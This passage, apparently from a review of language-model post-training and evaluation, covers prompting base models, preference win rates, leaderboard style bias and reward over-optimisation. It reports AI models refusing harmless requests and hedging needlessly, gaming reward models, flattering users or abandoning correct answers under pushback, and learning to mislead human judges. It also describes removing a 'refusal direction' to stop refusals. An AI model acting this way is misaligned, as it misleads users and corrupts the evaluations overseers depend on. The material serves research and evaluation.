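The win rate rose from 2.4 to 24.4 per cent, but only to 10.4 per cent without the first rule. The calculation multiplies each base probability by a factor, as the RLHF solution does, but its factors apply to single tokens and were not learned from preferences. The adjusted base model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons with a model tuned on about a thousand examples.

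### Where prompting falls short

Zhao and colleagues ran URIAL on nine base models and compared each with its developer's own tuned version. The table gives MT-Bench scores for five of the nine, for both turns of the conversation.

| Model | Turn 1, prompted base | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, prompted base | Turn 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
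| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model scored higher than the tuned version on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study. The tuned version scored higher on the second turn in all nine pairs. For GPT-4, the gap grew from one point on the first turn to four on the second.

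A comparison over several turns needs a prompt with multi-turn examples. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, which accounts for some of the second-turn gap. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a full point below the tuned version. LIMA had a similar weakness. In six of ten live conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

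Adding more examples of the same kind to the prompt doesn't close the gap. First-turn scores levelled off at around 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. But on Llama-3.1-8B, prompting beat fine-tuning on the first turn when both used the same 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match it.

The official tuned versions had far more training than the models in any of these experiments, so their lead could come from style, skill or both. There is fairly good evidence that conversational SFT adds little new knowledge. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer parameters. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began and left the rest to pretrained knowledge, and its answers were the most factually correct. Full fine-tuning changed word probabilities throughout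 the answers, and the models made more factual errors, often using words from training examples on similar subjects. LoRA with 1,000 examples even beat full fine-tuning with 326,000. But the study covers only single-turn answers and open instruction datasets, and Ghosh and colleagues warn against extending its findings to fine-tuning meant to teach a skill.

That exception matters for current models, which spend much of their post-training on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had already said that tuning may still be necessary for those subjects and for interactive agents. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

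Part of the dispute is about what words mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the superficial alignment hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters variously argue that tuning needs few examples, can change few parameters, or can be replaced by a prompt. Critics, including Lambert in 2025, take the hypothesis to mean that a model that already has a capability should reach its best score after very little tuning. Many tasks need a lot of tuning, so these critics call the hypothesis incomplete. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. It applies this definition to SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training.

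The critics' evidence doesn't settle whether the skill was missing. A base model might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, and long training might make that solution routine. Whether such training is superficial depends on whether one counts the rare success as a capability or needs the answer on the first attempt. Sampling the base model repeatedly can at least show whether it sometimes succeeds. In a fair comparison, a prompt can remove most of the base model's disadvantage from not knowing the format, but evaluators should not expect it to replace training on hard problems.

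### Base models that have already seen assistants

All of this assumes the base model has learned only from ordinary text, which is often untrue of recent ones. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and the chat models 90 per cent. Each group refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests. Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse during fine-tuning and not before.

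The team also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the networks' average internal activity on harmless requests from their average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

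Commenters objected that these might not be pure base models. Qwen's developers had put instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models into the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next generation, and may have done something similar with Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. ChatGPT transcripts were also common on the web by the time both models were trained. Refusals by the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, are harder to explain this way, because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though bluntly, sometimes replying that it did not understand. Removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals.

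At a commenter's suggestion, Kissane and colleagues tested Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. It refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense. When they added a short description of a helpful, polite AI assistant to the prompt, it refused all of them, again often by claiming to be incapable. There is no matching figure for harmless requests, so this does not show that Pythia could tell the two apart. But the rise from 13 to 100 per cent shows how much a base model's behaviour can depend on two sentences of description, and why the researchers advise against reading much into exact refusal rates.

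The evidence from Pythia and LLaMA 1 suggests that some refusal comes from ordinary text, in which assistants sometimes say no. The fluent, chat-like refusals of Qwen and Gemma may come more from assistant data. Hewitt and colleagues worried that such data might also explain their own results, so they repeated the answers-only experiment on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data. It won 43.7 per cent of its comparisons, almost the same as Llama-2-7B, so instruction following can be easy to bring out even without such data.

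Developers of newer models often mix instructions into the training data deliberately, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the midtraining of Olmo 3 Base. Even a small share of such data could matter. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing a model's output to its training text, reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of the previous generation, OLMo 2, was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in midtraining and 1.6 billion in all of post-training. If instructions made up a twentieth of a midtraining set that size, they would total 1.7 billion tokens, more than all of post-training and far more than the roughly 750,000 in LIMA's entire dataset.

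A researcher can avoid midtraining data by using an earlier checkpoint, where the developer has released one. But midtraining also builds ability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that its specialised late-stage data significantly improved results on many benchmarks. If the earlier checkpoint loses to the tuned model, the gap therefore includes whatever midtraining added. A comparison with the finished base model leaves out any assistant behaviour that midtraining taught. Where both checkpoints are public, it is best to test both with the same prompt and report the two gaps separately.

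## Comparing answers by human preference

Once the base model has a good prompt and a rule for when to stop, the most direct comparison is to show people an answer from each model and ask which they prefer. People can judge qualities that are hard to score automatically, such as whether a story is good or whether advice suits the person who asked. But length, layout, tone and the instructions they are given also sway their choices.

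### Running the comparison

The prompts used to compare answers should come from real use. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI customers whose prompts were not used in training. Public test sets would have been a poor substitute because they favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18 per cent of the customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

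Each model answers every prompt. The researcher then removes anything that shows which model wrote which answer, and shuffles the order within each pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that language models favour particular positions when they judge, so shuffling is essential if the judge is a language model. The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. The tuned model's win rate is its wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Some studies drop ties instead, which pushes the win rate further from 50 per cent.

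Suppose judges compare 400 pairs of answers and prefer the tuned model's answer in 280 of them. The win rate is 70 per cent, and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the result is 70 ± 4.5 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. If 20 judges rate 20 pairs each, one judge who prefers long answers affects 20 results, and the true margin is wider.

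### Turning choices into scores

A win rate depends on the opponent, so a comparison of several models needs a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models apply to single answers, can also give each language model one score, s:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B))

In an invented example, judges cast 100 votes on each pairing of a base model, its SFT version and its fully tuned version. The SFT model beats the base model 75 times. The log odds are log(75/25) = 1.10, so its score is 1.10 higher. The tuned model beats the SFT model 60 times, which adds log(60/40) = 0.41. From these two results alone, Bradley–Terry predicts that the tuned model would beat the base model 82 per cent of the time. If the tuned model actually wins only 70 of those 100 votes, no set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the researcher looks for the scores that make the actual votes most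 probable. Finding those scores is a logistic regression, as *SciArena* (2025) explains for its own leaderboard.

| Comparison | Actual wins in 100 | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| SFT over base | 75 | 70 |
| Tuned over SFT | 60 | 55 |
| Tuned over base | 70 | 75 |

Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, and add a constant. With the base model at 1000, the SFT model gets 1150 and the tuned model 1188. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

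The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, then switched to Bradley–Terry. People still call its scores Elo scores, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Elo gives recent results more weight, whereas Bradley–Terry counts all votes equally because it assumes the models do not change.

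Bradley–Terry also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how often one model beats another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested this assumption on Arena's votes and found that it fails for models that resemble each other. The plain win rate doesn't require this assumption, and it is enough for comparing a single base model with its tuned version.

### The first large results

OpenAI tried preference tuning on summaries before it built InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to compare each model's summary of a Reddit post with one written by a person. The raters preferred the summary from a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger with supervised training only, the figure was 43 per cent. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, but after a correction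 for length they still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

The larger model in that comparison had already learned from example summaries, so the result shows what training on preferences adds to SFT and provides little evidence about base models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and also found large gains, though GPT-3.5 judged the outputs.

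The InstructGPT study extended the test from one task to whatever customers typed. The table shows how often judges preferred InstructGPT to five alternatives, all based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For two of these, the team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0, which are collections of public language tasks with instructions attached.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate, with 95 per cent interval |
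|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the contractors' answers | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT still led the largest GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the prompt with examples. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team kept the one whose answers got the highest scores from the reward model. InstructGPT was also trained to get high scores from the reward model.

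InstructGPT's win rate of 85 per cent against GPT-3 is a lead of 301 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and its win rate of 71 per cent against the prompted GPT-3 is a lead of 156. An hour of prompt writing therefore closed nearly half the gap. InstructGPT did slightly better against the SFT model than against the prompted GPT-3, which suggests that the prompted model was stronger than the SFT model. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues measured every model against one common baseline, the SFT model did better than the prompted GPT-3. The intervals in the table overlap, so it does not establish which of the two is stronger.

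The choice of prompts may have biased the comparison, because most came from people who already used early InstructGPT models and wrote plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

They also hired a second group of judges who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the particular preferences of the people who trained it. Two contractors from the original team agreed on the better answer 72.6 per cent of the time, and two from the new group 77.3 per cent. If every pair of answers were equally contested, an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent would mean that judges split 84 to 16 on each. Some of GPT-3's wins therefore probably reflect differences between judges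 rather than better answers.

The contractors also recorded specific faults, which help to explain their choices. InstructGPT more often followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and less often missed the point of the instruction entirely. On closed tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it invented content 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The contractors could check for invented content because they had the source text in front of them.

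### Helpfulness, caution and needless refusals

The results on toxic language were less favourable. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the openings of passages from a public dataset, some already offensive, and measured how toxic the continuations were. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the two were about equal, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

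This is expected of a model that has learned to follow instructions, including bad ones. The SFT model was the least toxic in the test, but judges liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or broken. So neither a high win rate nor a low toxicity score is enough to show that a model is both safe and one people would want to use.

Judges can also reward too much caution. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told the contractors to value humility about what one knows. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

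A needless refusal is the extreme form of this. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer because it mistakes the request for one about violence. Whether tuning makes such refusals more common has to be measured for each model. In the three pairs of base and chat models that Kissane and colleagues compared, the chat models refused harmful requests far more often than their base models did, but on average they refused harmless requests no more often.

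An overall win rate can easily hide refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose a tuned model refuses 5 per cent of harmless prompts, loses all of those comparisons and wins 70 per cent of the rest. Its win rate is 66.5 per cent, and the 3.5-point drop is within the margin of error of a 400-pair comparison. If the test also includes harmful prompts on which judges reward a refusal, wins on those prompts may offset the drop completely. It is better to separate harmful and harmless prompts and report how often each model refuses in each group.

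Even then, the judges may not know what the user would have wanted. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors to mark which answers were potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. The contractors saw only the prompt, not the situation behind it. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one judged each comparison. Arena avoids part of this problem because the person who votes also wrote the prompt. But its visitors are volunteers who may be testing the models for fun, and neither they nor the 40 contractors are a representative sample of the public.

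### Length and formatting

Tuned models tend to write long answers with headings, lists and bold type. If people like that look for its own sake, some of the tuned model's lead is unrelated to the content of its answers. Earlier studies, including one by Singhal and colleagues, linked preferences to length, and the pattern depends on whether the judge is a person, a language model or a reward model. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

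The usual correction adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The regression estimates γ along with a score for each model, so γ comes mainly from answers that are longer or shorter than usual for the models that wrote them. Setting d to zero then corrects for length. Suppose a tuned model wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with a base model, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and γ is 0.25. The correction lowers the log odds of a win from 1.10 to 0.85, which gives a win rate of 70 per cent. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, reports a length-controlled win rate based on the same idea.

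LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the correction there as "style control" in a 2024 post, *Does style matter?*, and the ranking changed. Arena found that length had the largest effect and formatting a much smaller one. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. It adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages.

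Other leaderboards in 2026 use similar corrections, though they differ in what they include. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adds a correction for the time an answer takes to load. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version of style control that counts emojis and rates how positive or negative the answer sounds. Compar:IA, the French government's arena, corrects for length and formatting by default.

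In July 2026, switching the correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on Compar:IA, and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,000 French votes from the site to find which features go with winning. In a regression on formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning. Adding length and language to the regression reduced the figure to 11 per cent. Longer answers had 8 per cent higher odds, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 17 per cent higher odds. Long answers usually contain more bold type and more lists, so these data don't show exactly how much each feature contributes.

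In a separate formatting analysis, bold type gave an answer a 30 per cent advantage in conversations with a single question but 7 per cent in longer ones. Perhaps people who continue a conversation care less about appearance. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ in other ways.

To test whether the correction makes a ranking more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. For the 38 models on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.72 without any correction, 0.70 with the formatting correction and 0.64 with all the features. Correcting for formatting did not clearly improve agreement with any of the seven ability benchmarks they tried. This is probably because good structure and completeness are part of a good answer and better models provide more of both, so a correction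 removes some quality along with the bias. Separating the two would require an experiment that changes the layout but not the content. Until someone has done that for the models in question, it is sensible to publish both the corrected and uncorrected results, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend.

The French study's correlation of 0.72 is much higher than another recent study would suggest. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary benchmark scores to predict which of two large models would rank higher for helpfulness. The predictions were right only 48 or 54 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the preferences. But those preferences came from reward models rather than people, so the French result is better evidence about human votes.

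Using a language model as the judge instead of a person doesn't remove the bias. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that such judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety. Nearly all the scores for prompted base models in the previous section came from such judges, so this bias may explain some of URIAL's success with numbered lists and friendly openings.

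### When developers aim at the vote

Judges' biases become a bigger problem once developers train models on the judges' preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a model can rank higher by using the lists, links, bold type and emojis that judges like, and that biased examples are enough to introduce a significant bias even when they make up less than 1 per cent of the training data.

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, is the best-known case. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog, claimed an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.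 The experimental version ranked 2nd, or 5th with style control, while the standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

Arena thought Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental.

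Style control moved the experimental version down by three places, but the standard version ranked 27 places below that. Many models on the list had nearly equal scores, so the gap in ability may be smaller than it looks. Even so, length and formatting seem to explain only part of the experimental version's advantage. Tone, which the 2025 version of style control did not measure, may explain more. Anyone comparing a base model with a tuned one should therefore check that the tuned model in the test is the one people can use.

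Developers could also gain from testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Arena scores depend partly on luck because each rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is too high on average. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

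The error on those scores was about 21 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high by luck. An extra 20 points raises the expected win rate against an equal model only from 50 to 53 per cent, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not show how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

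Companies whose models appear on Arena can also collect the prompts that visitors type and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning set from 0 to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra Arena data helped little on other tasks.

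## Checking whether preferred answers are also correct

Training a model for approval teaches it to give answers that judges like, which are correct only as far as the judges can recognise correct answers. InstructGPT's answers about the socks and the cannonball illustrate this limit. Near the end of the sock answer, InstructGPT wrote that no hard scientific evidence supports the theories it had reported, but it never pointed out that people don't eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model didn't learn to challenge false assumptions because too few of its training prompts contained them.

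InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball hedged, but it was still better than GPT-3's, which claimed that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the ball would bounce off it. The last outcome InstructGPT listed as likely, that the pumpkin would be completely obliterated, is about right. A judge who preferred this answer would have chosen well, but a reward model trained on that choice could still learn to score hedging highly.

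A wrong answer can get a high reward because the reward model mispredicts what people would prefer, or because the people themselves missed the mistake.

### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model can be right about nearly everything a model writes and still lead training astray, because training shifts probability towards whatever scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers to one prompt. Before tuning, a model gives each of two ordinary answers 49 per cent of the time and an odd one 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the score for some irrelevant feature, say a confident tone. Suppose the odd answer scores 1 on that feature and the others 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the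 tuned model gives these results:

| KL penalty β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Odd answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before tuning) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light tuning improves the answers, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly and the odd one is still rare. Stronger tuning raises the average reward further but makes the answers much worse than they were before tuning.

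Some errors in a reward are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates all answers equally still ranks them perfectly. The dangerous errors are those among the highest-scoring answers. In the mathematical analysis of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward that ranks the best 10 per cent of answers correctly but misgrades the rest soon brings a model close to the best achievable win rate.

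### The rise and fall, measured

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They had it pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

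They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the network unchanged, but the answers it selects still follow a different distribution from the original one, at a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed these curves:

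best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The score starts at 0, which is the average of the model before optimisation. On the best-of-n curve the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
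|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 10, but a better one than no selection. The score would not return to 0 until about 24 million answers. Beating the base model therefore doesn't rule out heavy over-optimisation.

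Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and four passes over the same data were no better than one. The KL penalty kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect resembled ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

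Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then only a fraction of any gain in the proxy score is real:

real share = variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the improvement but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

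In one example, Gao and colleagues asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Of 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model gave that 0.55, more than it had given the sponge. The gold model is also a reward model and can be wrong. The experiment measures how far the two models' scores differ, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

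*Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already reported the pattern with human judges in 2020. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimisation made the judges like them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted DPO-type methods well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Newer reward models don't clearly solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better on validation tests, but that this advantage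 shrinks, and often reverses, when developers train a model against them.

### Agreement at the cost of truth

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would pass on their mistakes. The best-studied result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user rather than telling the truth.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure". When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants used that name in their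 analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five were tuned models, so these tests alone can't show that tuning was responsible. The researchers therefore examined the preference data, using GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features. A logistic regression on those labels correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 per cent.

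Preference data can encourage some forms of sycophancy and discourage others. Stronger optimisation against Claude 2's reward model likewise increased some forms and reduced others. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model gave more truthful answers when Sharma and colleagues began the model's input with a conversation in which the user asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

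In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

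OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it relies on the company's own interpretation of several changes made at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that researchers often can't tell whether a rise in sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or the two together.

Users may also be poor judges of how flattery affects them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models made people less willing to act considerately and more dependent on the model, misled novices who were solving problems, and increased extreme attitudes and overconfidence. Participants in the experiments on considerate behaviour, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, still rated the flattering answers as better, so a preference test would have favoured those answers.

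### Where in training the agreement appears

Yang and colleagues tested every training stage of three open model families and found plenty of sycophancy in the base models, which is evidence against preference tuning being its source. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in per cent. In the first test, the models answered mathematical and medical questions and were then given four increasingly elaborate rebuttals.

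| Behaviour | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a correct answer to a wrong one after rebuttals | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50 is neutral) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the premise when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three families and tests, the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and SFT.

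Their evidence doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause, however. The researchers acknowledge that the SFT data could have introduced a tendency to agree, because much of it came from frontier models that had already been through preference tuning. The largest late increase in the table, from 81.8 to 93.5, came during the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Yang and colleagues count this stage as training on verifiable rewards, but Olmo 3's developers also used a language model to judge chat answers during it, and that model's preferences might have caused the increase.

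*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds a larger role for DPO in the same model's sycophancy. Training the SFT version on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that also learn from rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. The preferred answers may not look sycophantic at all, because the model learns how they differ from the rejected ones.

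Studies disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 base and tuned checkpoints, and in one test the prompt included a claim that a wrong option was correct. Every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Tuned models ranked the sources in nearly the same order, so this deference comes from pretraining.

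In the other test, the model answered correctly and the user then objected without giving a reason or another answer. Yao and colleagues split the questions into fifths by how strongly each model had favoured its answer. The three base models they could measure kept at least 80 per cent of their correct answers in nearly every group. Released tuned models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had favoured weakly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had favoured most strongly. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer, tuned models switched to it 61 to 100 per cent of the time.

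Base models gave way far more often in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test. The rebuttals included arguments and citations, so base models may have deferred to them as they do to claims in a prompt. If so, base models yield to what looks like evidence, and post-training makes models more likely to yield without any.

Counting changed answers can understate how much a claim influences a model. A claim that shifts the log odds by 2 towards a wrong option overturns a correct answer that led by 1 but not one that led by 5. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made these leads two to twenty times as large, so a tuned model can change fewer answers than its base model even when the claim shifts its log odds just as much.

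### Wrong answers that people accept

An answer can mislead a judge without flattering them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. Their starting models had already been through SFT, so their comparison isolates the effect of RLHF better than a comparison with a base model would.

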